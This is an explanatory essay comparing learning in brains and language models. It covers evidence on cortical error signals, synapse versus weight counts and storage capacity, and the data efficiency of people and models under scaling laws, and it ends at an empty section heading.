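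In the best test so far, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied synapses between living neurons outside the body. They made the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and another rate for the next 100. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 spikes a second had strengthened the synapse, and a fall from 50 to 25 had weakened it. Steady firing at either rate had no lasting effect. Under the older Hebbian view, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, steady firing at 50 spikes a second should have strengthened the synapse most.

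This supports the part of the theory about single synapses, but it doesn't show whether a living cortex produces the right rises and falls in millions of neurons. O'Reilly's simulations have learned a range of cognitive tasks, but the case that the rule could support human-level intelligence rests on its resemblance to backpropagation.

### Error signals in living brains

Until recently, nobody had shown that individual neurons in the cortex receive different teaching signals. Experimenters could record neurons while an animal learned, but could not tell which ones should become more active. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by deciding in advance which neurons should do so. They used the activity of two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to rotate a striped pattern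 on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away.

The researchers compared activity near the cell bodies with activity in the distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other areas tends to arrive. In all six mice, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group and weak in the second when the error was shrinking, and the pattern reversed when it was growing. A single broadcast signal such as dopamine would have affected both groups the same way.

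When the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites, the tailored error signals vanished and learning suffered. The light also made the neurons active less often, so the loss of these signals may not fully explain the effect on learning. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and Mark Harnett, who led it, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that it was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

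Tailored signals rule out the simplest form of trial and error as the whole explanation, but several other theories predict them. The signals in the mice followed the rate at which the error was changing, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues do not yet know where the signals come from, or how far they guide changes in synapses rather than help with the task at that moment.

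Theorists also disagree about whether the brain has dedicated error neurons. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, citing responses to unexpected events in people, monkeys, mice and birds. O'Reilly finds no significant evidence for the separate pathways that such neurons would need. Max and colleagues simulated a circuit with error neurons that runs continuously, without separate phases. It performed as well as backpropagation in networks of up to five areas, while two rival models that compute errors inside dendrites failed to scale beyond two areas.

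Those networks were tiny, and one of the tasks needed only six neurons. To save computing time, Max and colleagues also set the backward weights to a noisy copy of the forward ones instead of letting the circuit learn them. They had in mind a learning method that could produce such a match, but did not include it in these tests. The results therefore support the circuit's design more than its solution to weight transport.

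### How Hinton's position changed

Hinton spent decades looking for a way the brain could do something like backpropagation. In 1988 he and James McClelland published an early attempt based on differences in activity. "Backpropagation and the brain", which he published with Timothy Lillicrap and others in 2020, proposes that feedback connections alter neurons' activity and that the resulting differences serve as error signals. Equilibrium propagation and O'Reilly's theory both belong to this broad family of theories.

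By October 2023, Hinton thought the brain might have the worse learning method. In a panel discussion published by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre for intelligence research, he said that digital systems that use backpropagation and can run in many identical copies are "maybe actually better than what we've got".

The two positions are compatible. Hinton still believes that the brain gets gradients somehow, as he told Sana, and a brain could follow a rough gradient while a computer follows an exact one. But his 2023 remark combined the learning rule with the ability to make copies, which would be an advantage under any rule. His remaining point, about knowledge packed into fewer weights, depends on how one counts a brain's connections.

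### Does backpropagation beat the brain's rule?

The experiments compare backpropagation with people's guesses about how the brain learns, so they do not show that backpropagation learns better than the brain. A guess that performs badly may be wrong about the brain. Bartunov and colleagues argued that the brain seems to have a powerful general-purpose learning rule, because people learn difficult tasks that evolution never prepared them for. A proposed rule that cannot learn to recognise photographs is then a poor candidate, unless the brain makes up for it with abilities that the test left out. On this reasoning, feedback alignment's 93% error on ImageNet is evidence against feedback alignment as a theory of the brain and reveals little about how well the brain learns.

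Defenders of backpropagation can reply that decades of searching have produced no better rule. O'Reilly says that "nothing else even comes close" and thinks it increasingly unlikely that anyone will find something more powerful. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reviewed many kinds of network, including some with brain-like spikes, and found that the largest demonstrations still depend on backpropagation or close relatives. If a much better rule existed, we might expect some of this work to have found it.

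This is real evidence, but the hardware used in the search was not neutral. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that mainstream chips handle large, regular batches of arithmetic well but scattered local updates poorly. A rule that suits neurons could therefore look bad on the machines researchers use to test it.

The failed search also supports the view that the brain approximates backpropagation, which Hinton's argument does not require. O'Reilly reasons that the brain must do so because nothing else is powerful enough. If so, brains and digital networks learn by nearly the same rule, and backpropagation is better only to the extent that the brain's approximation loses something, which might be modest. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience told Quanta Magazine that his team's rule, which combines selective feedback from attention with a broadcast reward signal, is only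 two to three times slower than backpropagation. A gap of that size would matter much less than the ability to train thousands of copies of a digital network at once.

An exact gradient is also not necessarily the best guide to learning, because a real update changes many weights at once, and the changes can interfere with one another. Results from prospective configuration on small problems suggest that a rule that accounts for this interference can sometimes learn more from each example.

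Researchers would have to find the brain's learning rule before they could compare it directly with backpropagation. Yamins and his colleagues took a step towards this by training 1,056 artificial networks under different rules. They could identify the rule from how the activity of a sample of units changed over time. If the same method worked on recordings from animals, engineers could run the brain's rule and backpropagation in the same network on the same data.

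## Counting connections: synapses against parameters

Hinton based his claim that backpropagation beats the brain's learning rule on a comparison of connection counts. In an October 2023 television interview, published as CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do". He took this to suggest that the chatbot had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

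If a chatbot knows a thousand times as much as a person, as Hinton had said that May, and has a hundredth as many connections, each of its connections holds 100,000 times as much knowledge. But more knowledge per connection is evidence of a better learning rule only if the brain had as much to learn from and uses its connections for the same purposes.

### Synapses in a brain

Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, multiplied 86 billion neurons by about 7,000 synapses each and got 600 trillion, six times Hinton's figure. This total is probably too high, because 7,000 is typical only of neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The map of mouse visual cortex gave a similar average, about 6,200 per neuron, with 524 million synapses for some 84,000 neurons.

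About 16 billion human neurons are in the cortex. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and most of those receive only about four synapses each. At 7,000 synapses each, the cortical neurons would have 112 trillion in total, and estimates based on counts in samples of human cortex are about 150 trillion. Hinton's 100 trillion is therefore a reasonable round number.

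### Weights in a model

Hinton's figure for chatbots was less certain because OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 he put the number of connections at 500 billion to a trillion.

Some developers publish the sizes of their models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights for the open model that the Beijing company released in July 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the largest model yet whose weights anyone can download, and reported that Alibaba planned to release Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion. The French company Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Elon Musk said his company's Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

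Many large models are now "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small part of the network picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights, or 3.7%, for each token. The number of active weights determines how much computing a token takes. But a fact can be stored in any of the experts, so the total number of weights is the right figure to compare with a count of all the brain's synapses.

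For models whose sizes are secret, the best available estimates are rough. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on obscure facts that could not be worked out by reasoning, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Among 93 open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights. Li used this trend to estimate the undisclosed sizes of other models from their scores. Among mixtures of experts, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores and active size only 41%, which supports using total size.

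| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | – | stated by Musk |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | – | announced by Alibaba |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | – | estimated by Li |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | – | estimated by Li |

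The ranges in brackets should contain the true size nine times out of ten. Li estimated that Grok 4 has 2 trillion weights, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. That range includes the figure of about 3 trillion implied by Musk, who said that a planned model with 6 trillion weights would be double Grok 4's size, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The method can go badly wrong when a model declines to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a fifth of the size of the older Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

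Li's estimates can't help test Hinton's argument. They assume that a model that stores more knowledge has more weights, so using them to calculate knowledge per weight would be circular. The disclosed sizes don't depend on that assumption. If Kimi K3 replaces Hinton's trillion-connection chatbot in the comparison, the brain has about 36 times as many connections as the model, rather than 100 times.

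### How much a weight can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704 bits.

After training, the probability a model gives to the correct token shows how much it has stored. A model that has learned nothing gives it a probability of 1 in 2,048. If the probability has risen to one half, someone who had the model would need only one more bit to identify the token, so the model has stored the other ten. The researchers added up these savings over all the strings:

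bits stored = (number of strings × 704) − bits still needed with the model's help.

The researchers trained each model on increasingly large sets of strings until the amount it stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, the contents of some 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Each weight took up 16 bits of memory, and doubling this to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision added no capacity.

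At 3.6 bits each, a trillion weights would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. But the models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights, so this estimate assumes the same rate for models 50,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues also note that training may not find the best weights, so their figure is a lower bound on capacity for random strings.

Other tests have given lower figures. Li cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a version of the random-data experiment in which small networks memorised about 0.78 bits of random labels per weight. On these figures, a trillion weights would hold between 0.8 and 3.6 trillion bits.

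What a model knows also depends on more than its capacity. The 20-trillion-token training set in the earlier calculation contained about 75 trillion bits, about 20 times what a trillion weights can hold at 3.6 bits each. A model that size cannot memorise all of it, so it has to find patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues saw this happen in small models trained on real text. The models memorised individual passages until they were nearly full, and with still larger datasets they memorised less and predicted unfamiliar text better.

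### How much a person remembers

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate of how much information human memory holds. He analysed experiments that tested people on text they had read, pictures they had seen, or words and music they had heard. In many of the tests, people had to recognise the right answer, so even a vague memory counted. People retained roughly two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, after allowing for forgetting, that comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

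A trillion weights at 3.6 bits each could hold 3,600 times Landauer's figure. This matches the "thousands of times" in Hinton's MIT abstract, although at 0.78 bits per weight the ratio would be only 780. Both ratios compare the most that a model could store with what people actually retained. Landauer's figure also leaves out most of what people cannot report in a memory test, such as how to balance on a bicycle or recognise a friend's walk.

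### How much a synapse can store

Comparing capacity with capacity reverses the result. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals from both cells, so a precise learning process should have made them the same size.

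The paired synapses differed in size by only about 8%, while sizes across the whole sample varied about 60-fold. That range fits about 26 reliably distinguishable sizes, so a synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). If all 100 trillion synapses in a human brain could store that much, the total would be 470 trillion bits, about 130 times the capacity of a trillion-weight model.

| | Bits | Compared with a trillion weights |
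|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model, at 3.6 bits per weight | 3.6 trillion | – |
| What a person remembers, by Landauer's estimate | 1 billion | 3,600 times less |
| 100 trillion synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion | 130 times more |

The figure for synapses is weakly supported. It comes from a small number of synapse pairs in one region of a rat's brain, and later work by some of the same researchers found only two to three bits per synapse in a neighbouring region.

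A larger problem is that the two capacity figures measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the states a synapse could be in. By that standard, a 16-bit weight holds nearly 16 bits, but training used only 3.6 of them. If the brain's learning rule could use only the same share of a synapse's 4.7 bits, each synapse would store about one bit, and the brain's capacity would be about 30 times the model's instead of 130.

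Counting only the information in synapse sizes also misses information in the wiring. Developers fix which units in a model can affect which others, but brains grow new synapses and remove old ones throughout life. If a new synapse could form with any of 1,000 neurons within reach, the choice of partner could carry about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's size.

### Why a person knows fewer facts

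By Landauer's estimate, the brain has about 100,000 synapses for every bit that a person remembers. A model can store more than three bits per weight. This difference is the strongest evidence for Hinton's argument. Landauer noticed that his estimate was far below the number of synapses, and suggested that the brain may work well because it uses storage lavishly.

But even a perfect learning rule would not let a person match the model. A century of learning at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second would supply only 32 billion bits, less than a hundredth of what a trillion weights can hold. People know fewer facts than chatbots mainly because they can read and hear so little in a lifetime, so the difference is not evidence of how well their synapses learn.

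Defenders of Hinton's argument might reply that the senses deliver much more than 10 bits a second. But if the brain keeps much of this, a person knows far more than memory tests show, and the premise that a chatbot knows more is in doubt.

### What else the synapses do

Much of the brain does work that a chatbot never has to do. The neuroscientist David Van Essen estimates that areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement make up about half of the human cortex. Other parts of the brain control breathing, body temperature and hunger. A person who knows little history may still be able to thread a needle on a moving train, a skill that a count of facts doesn't measure.

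This explains only part of the difference. If perception, movement and the body took up 90% of the synapses, the remaining 10 trillion would still be ten times the number of parameters in Hinton's chatbot. The share would have to be 99% for the two numbers to be equal.

Dividing synapses into those for facts and those for perception may also be a mistake. In *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a Microsoft Research podcast (Burger, Ahmad and Fusi), Subutai Ahmad of Numenta describes the cortex as roughly 100,000 columns of perhaps 50,000 neurons each. In Numenta's theory, every column receives its own input, sends signals to control movement and builds its own model of the world, and the columns then vote on what is there. If thousands of columns each learn what a coffee cup is like, the brain stores much of that knowledge thousands of times.

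Such repetition would make the brain look wasteful in a count of facts per synapse, but the columns could work at the same time, and losing a few would not erase the brain's knowledge of the cup. The theory is only one account of how the cortex works, and Ahmad's numbers are approximate. Multiplied together, they give 5 billion neurons, about a third of those in the cortex.

### Is a synapse worth one weight?

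All these comparisons treat a synapse as equal to a weight, but neurons are more complicated than the units in an artificial network. A unit in a simple network adds up only its current inputs, whereas a neuron's voltage and firing, as Stone explains, also depend on what it received a short time before. Several inputs that arrive close together on one branch of a neuron's dendrites can also have a much greater effect than the same inputs spread over the cell.

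In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure this complexity. They fed random input patterns to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict the firing to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. One type of receptor in the simulation makes nearby inputs reinforce one another. When the researchers removed it, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

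The successful networks had millions of weights, while the simulated neuron had only about 1,300 inputs. This suggests that it could take thousands of weights to match one synapse. In 2023, however, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed a network whose units, like a real neuron, have slowly fading memories of past inputs. It imitated the same simulation with fewer than 10,000 weights, or about eight for each input. So the earlier networks may have needed most of their weights only because they were poorly suited to the task.

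Weights that imitate a neuron also differ from weights that store what it has learned. Many of the imitating weights describe how the neuron responds to any input, and cells of the same type respond in much the same way. A more complex neuron can compute more with its synapses without necessarily storing more information.

If a synapse is nevertheless worth many weights, Hinton's comparison is even more puzzling, because the brain would have the equivalent of hundreds of trillions of weights, or more, and still know fewer facts than a chatbot.

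### Many connections, little experience

In later talks and interviews, Hinton has interpreted the numbers in a way more favourable to the brain. He has said that brains and language models solve different problems, because a brain has far more connections than a model and far less experience.

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses has 40,000 for each second of life. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens has one weight for every 20 tokens. The brain has many connections and little experience, so it makes sense for it to use many synapses to learn as much as possible from each event, while it makes sense for the model to fit as much as possible into each weight.

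On this view, the amount a chatbot knows per connection shows that backpropagation is good at packing information into a limited space, which the brain may never have needed to do.

### Why small models are so capable

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern raises a puzzle about this comparison in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had well under a trillion weights. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses is worth many weights, GPT-3 was perhaps a 100,000th the size of a brain, yet it seemed to know and do more than a 100,000th as much. Gwern asks what the brain's other 99,999 abilities could be, if each needs a network the size of GPT-3.

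Brains may instead be much larger than they need to be. Gwern points out that some children who lose half their brain early in life develop surprisingly well, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of a human's, compete with people on some tasks. A dragonfly can steer towards its prey using signals from 16 neurons. But brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution should have removed any that did nothing useful.

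Gwern proposes an answer close to Hinton's later view. Very large networks that learn from little data, with large changes to their weights, might memorise poorly but find more general rules. To test this, developers could train a network with several trillion weights for relatively few steps. Gwern thinks the proposal is unlikely to be right.

Li's results suggest a more modest explanation, that skills take up less room than facts. A method for adding numbers works for any numbers, so a network can store it once. Each museum's founding year has to be stored separately, and takes about nine bits even if the year has already been narrowed to a particular 500-year period. Li cites research which found that the model size needed for the same performance on general tests has halved about every 3.5 months.

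Knowledge of obscure facts has not followed this trend. Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for skills, scores would have risen by 1.3 points a month. A small model can therefore reason well while knowing little, and reasoning may need only a small fraction of the weights that broad knowledge of the world needs.

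This complicates Hinton's comparison, because he used the breadth of a chatbot's knowledge as evidence of how well it learns. Breadth depends heavily on the number of weights and the amount of training text. Reasoning skill would be a better test of a learning rule, but nobody knows how many synapses a person uses to reason.

### Room to grow

A human brain cannot get much larger without changes to the rest of the body. It makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but this limits adult brain size only loosely, since the brain more than triples in weight after birth.

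Signal delay is a problem for any large brain. If a brain doubled in width, height and depth, it would have eight times the volume, and signals would have to travel twice as far. In the insulated fibres that carry most long-distance signals, speed is roughly proportional to thickness, so the fibres would need to be twice as thick to keep the delay the same. Each fibre would then be twice as long, wide and deep and take up eight times the space, so the larger brain would have room for no more of them than the original.

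Brains can avoid some of this burden by keeping most connections short, and some animals have larger brains than ours. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, although fewer than 6 billion are in its cortex. But evolution changes brain size slowly. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, while the largest openly described language models grew about 16-fold in six years, from GPT-3's 175 billion weights in 2020 to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion in 2026.

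Developers can enlarge a model by adding chips. A model with 100 trillion two-byte weights would take up 200 terabytes of storage, which is manageable, but running it would be harder. If it used the same share of its weights for each token as Kimi K3 does, each token would need about 36 times as much computing as in Kimi K3. Using a smaller share would reduce this, but the weights would still have to be in fast memory across a great many chips, and signals between those chips take time too.

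Training is expensive even at today's sizes. Franzen reports that Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months to train its trillion-weight model. Adding weights also brings diminishing returns. On Li's test of facts, going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion weights would add about as many points as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, but would cost far more.

According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in April 2026 that his company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion weights. The larger has about a tenth as many connections as a human brain. Grok 5 had been due in the first quarter of 2026 but was still unreleased in early December. The company has also been using smaller models. Grok 4.5 has half as many weights as Musk's figure implies for Grok 4, and IANS reported in June that the model handling Grok's everyday work on the social network X had only half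 a trillion.

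## How much data each needs

Language models are trained on far more language than any person could take in, and they seem to need it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person hears or reads by adulthood, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

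People differ in how much language they hear and read. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper limit of about a million words a month on what a child hears. Someone who also reads two or three books a week may reach 400 million words by the age of 20. Children who hear little conversation may get only 100,000 words a month, or around 30 million by the age of 20, yet they can still learn a new board game at school. A training set of 20 trillion tokens contains 15 trillion words, which is 37,500 times the higher total and 500,000 times the lower one.

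Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, a person would encounter about 1.1 trillion words in that time and would need over a million years to encounter 15 trillion.

Patel also compares people and machines at physical tasks. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. People can learn to steer a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves.

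These two comparisons are less fair than the one for language. A self-driving network has to be small enough to run on a computer in the car, and smaller networks need more data. Its makers also want it to be much safer than a teenager with 20 hours of practice, and dangerous situations are so rare that a car must travel millions of miles to encounter many. The person steering the robot arm can already see, plan and judge distances, so they only have to learn the controls.

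### Would a larger model need less?

Larger models learn more from each token, so a model with as many connections as a brain might need much less text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarised the results in what researchers call the Chinchilla law, after one of their models:

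L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, here the error in predicting the next token, and N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to their results, with α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Because β is so small, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

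Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a developer who doubles N has to halve D. At the best balance between the two, a slightly larger model would lower the size term by exactly as much as the lost data would raise the data term. This happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term.

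If the model became infinitely large, the size term would vanish. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the model any worse. Since that term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of text could fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

An infinitely large model could match one trained on 20 trillion tokens with about 2.3 trillion, a reduction by a factor of nearly 9, which Patel rounds to 10. Those 2.3 trillion tokens would still be nearly 9,000 times what a person hears and reads. Most of the reduction wouldn't require an infinite model, because by the same formula, going from a trillion weights to 100 trillion, roughly the number of synapses in a brain, would cut the text needed by a factor of 6.

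The saving would be larger for models that developers deliberately keep small. Small models take less computing power to run, so developers often train them on much more text than the best balance between model size and data requires. For a model trained on ten times as much text as that balance requires, size accounts for more of the remaining loss, and an infinitely large model could match it with 29 times less data.

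### How far to trust the formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original constants. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, give a saving of 7.1. How one counts a model's weights matters less. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tried three methods whose counts differed by up to 15%, and the constants barely changed.

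Other sets of training runs give a wider range. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the Chinchilla law is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. They corrected this by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power. Because the power applies to both terms together, the formula for the saving stays the same. Their fits of the two laws to two sets of runs imply savings of 2.6 to 14.

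Even this range may be too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that matched the results at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these fits to much larger runs, the estimates of the computing needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The 8.5 figure is therefore a rough guide, although none of the fits comes near a saving of 50,000.

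Any such fit is also of limited use for understanding brains, because the law describes one way of training, in which a standard kind of network reads mostly fresh text with standard settings. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the least data for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per weight, because the losses were far higher than the law predicts. A person meets far less, about one word for every 500,000 synapses. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", which seems right, but the formula can't show how hard it would be to move a machine onto a better curve.

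### Making more of the same text

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while they could always collect more. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used to train models on it has grown fourfold a year. The paper therefore tests how much a model can learn from a fixed 200 million tokens when computing is unlimited. That is about as much language as a person meets by adulthood.

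The usual approach soon failed. When a model was trained on the same text too many times, it overfitted: it kept improving on the training text but got worse on new text. Adding weights eventually reduced performance too, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

Stronger weight decay solved much of the problem. This common technique shrinks every weight a little at each update, so a weight stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With that setting, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the benefit of size grew much faster than the Chinchilla law predicts.

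The team then trained several models from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, works partly because each model learns different patterns in the text. The table shows how much more data the usual recipe would need to do as well.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion weights, strong weight decay | 2.1× | trained model |
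| The same, infinitely large | 2.3× | extrapolation |
| Five models with 1.4 billion weights each | 3.75× | trained models |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 5.2× | extrapolation |

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one model the size of a single member, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They reported a bigger saving when they gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Eight models that each trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on mathematics tests when they worked together. One model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the ordinary training used poor settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

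The easiest way to get more out of a dataset is to train on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but the gains fall quickly after that. Better training settings allow more useful repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay makes a model slightly worse if it is trained on each text once, but much less prone to overfitting if the text is repeated many times.

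Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches also help. A model with 1.5 billion weights, training on a billion tokens, stopped improving after 8 passes with a large batch but kept improving for 20 with a small one. Joining the documents differently on each pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary raised the 20 passes to 32. Min suggests that small batches work because their noisier gradients make it harder for the model to memorise particular passages.

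Small batches leave little text to divide among many copies of a model, so they conflict with the advantage that Hinton stresses most. Updates must happen one after another, and Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text could take over 20 years to reach its best result. Min also tried DiLoCo and other ways of keeping the benefit of small batches while training in parallel, but none helped as clearly or consistently. A developer may therefore have to choose between faster training and more learning per token.

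Even a 17-fold saving would leave most of the gap between models and people. We cannot simply multiply these savings by the Chinchilla law's factor of 8.5, because Kim and colleagues' estimates already include the benefit of larger models.

### Evolution as training

Perhaps people seem to need little data only because evolution did most of the training. Frank describes two versions of this idea. Babies may be born with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with brains wired to acquire it very quickly.

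Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte for each letter.) Six billion bits is one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so genes cannot set the strength of each synapse separately.

But a short set of instructions can build something complicated. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, and its genome is about as large as ours. A genome is too small to hold a large store of facts, but it could still encode skills and useful expectations about the world.

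Such expectations help people learn a new game much faster. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game, then changed its graphics so that ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognisable. The rules stayed the same, but the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A network that starts from random weights begins every game in roughly the same position as the people who played the altered version. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge was inherited and how much they had learned as children.

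Patel's second objection applies to both evolution and childhood as explanations. If early training explained the gap, a language model that had finished its general training should learn further skills as easily as an educated person does. Instead, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill. The model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

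### Sights and sounds

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that, including the other senses, a person receives the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a training set of 20 trillion tokens would be only 200 times as large.

Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so the missing billions of tokens cannot explain why people are clever. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern adds that raw sensory data is extremely repetitive. Someone sitting at a screen sees almost the same picture from one second to the next. Gwern also observes that training on images as well as text has not made language models learn much faster.

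The argument from blindness and deafness shows that no single sense is essential, but not that people could learn as quickly without any rich experience of the world. Blind children still hear and touch things, and deaf children still see, so each group keeps a large part of the sensory stream. Patel also assumes that deaf people who use sign language take in far fewer words, but a child with signing parents is surrounded by language from birth. Deaf children who meet no sign language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, which suggests that early language matters a great deal and need not be spoken.

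### Choosing what to learn

Children also influence the data they get. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, who co-wrote the study behind Lancaster University's article, points out that children crawl towards new toys, put things in their mouths and point at whatever interests them. Adults often respond by naming the object, so the child hears the word while attending to the object. A language model normally gets its training text in an order unrelated to what it needs to learn next.

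In theory, choosing one's own examples can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a material melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range can find the melting point to within a degree in ten tests, while testing temperatures at random would take about a thousand.

Real children seem to choose much less cleverly. Gwern notes that they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound he made. An adult who thought about each move would learn faster, although some repetition that looks pointless might help a child practise.

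### Built-in goals

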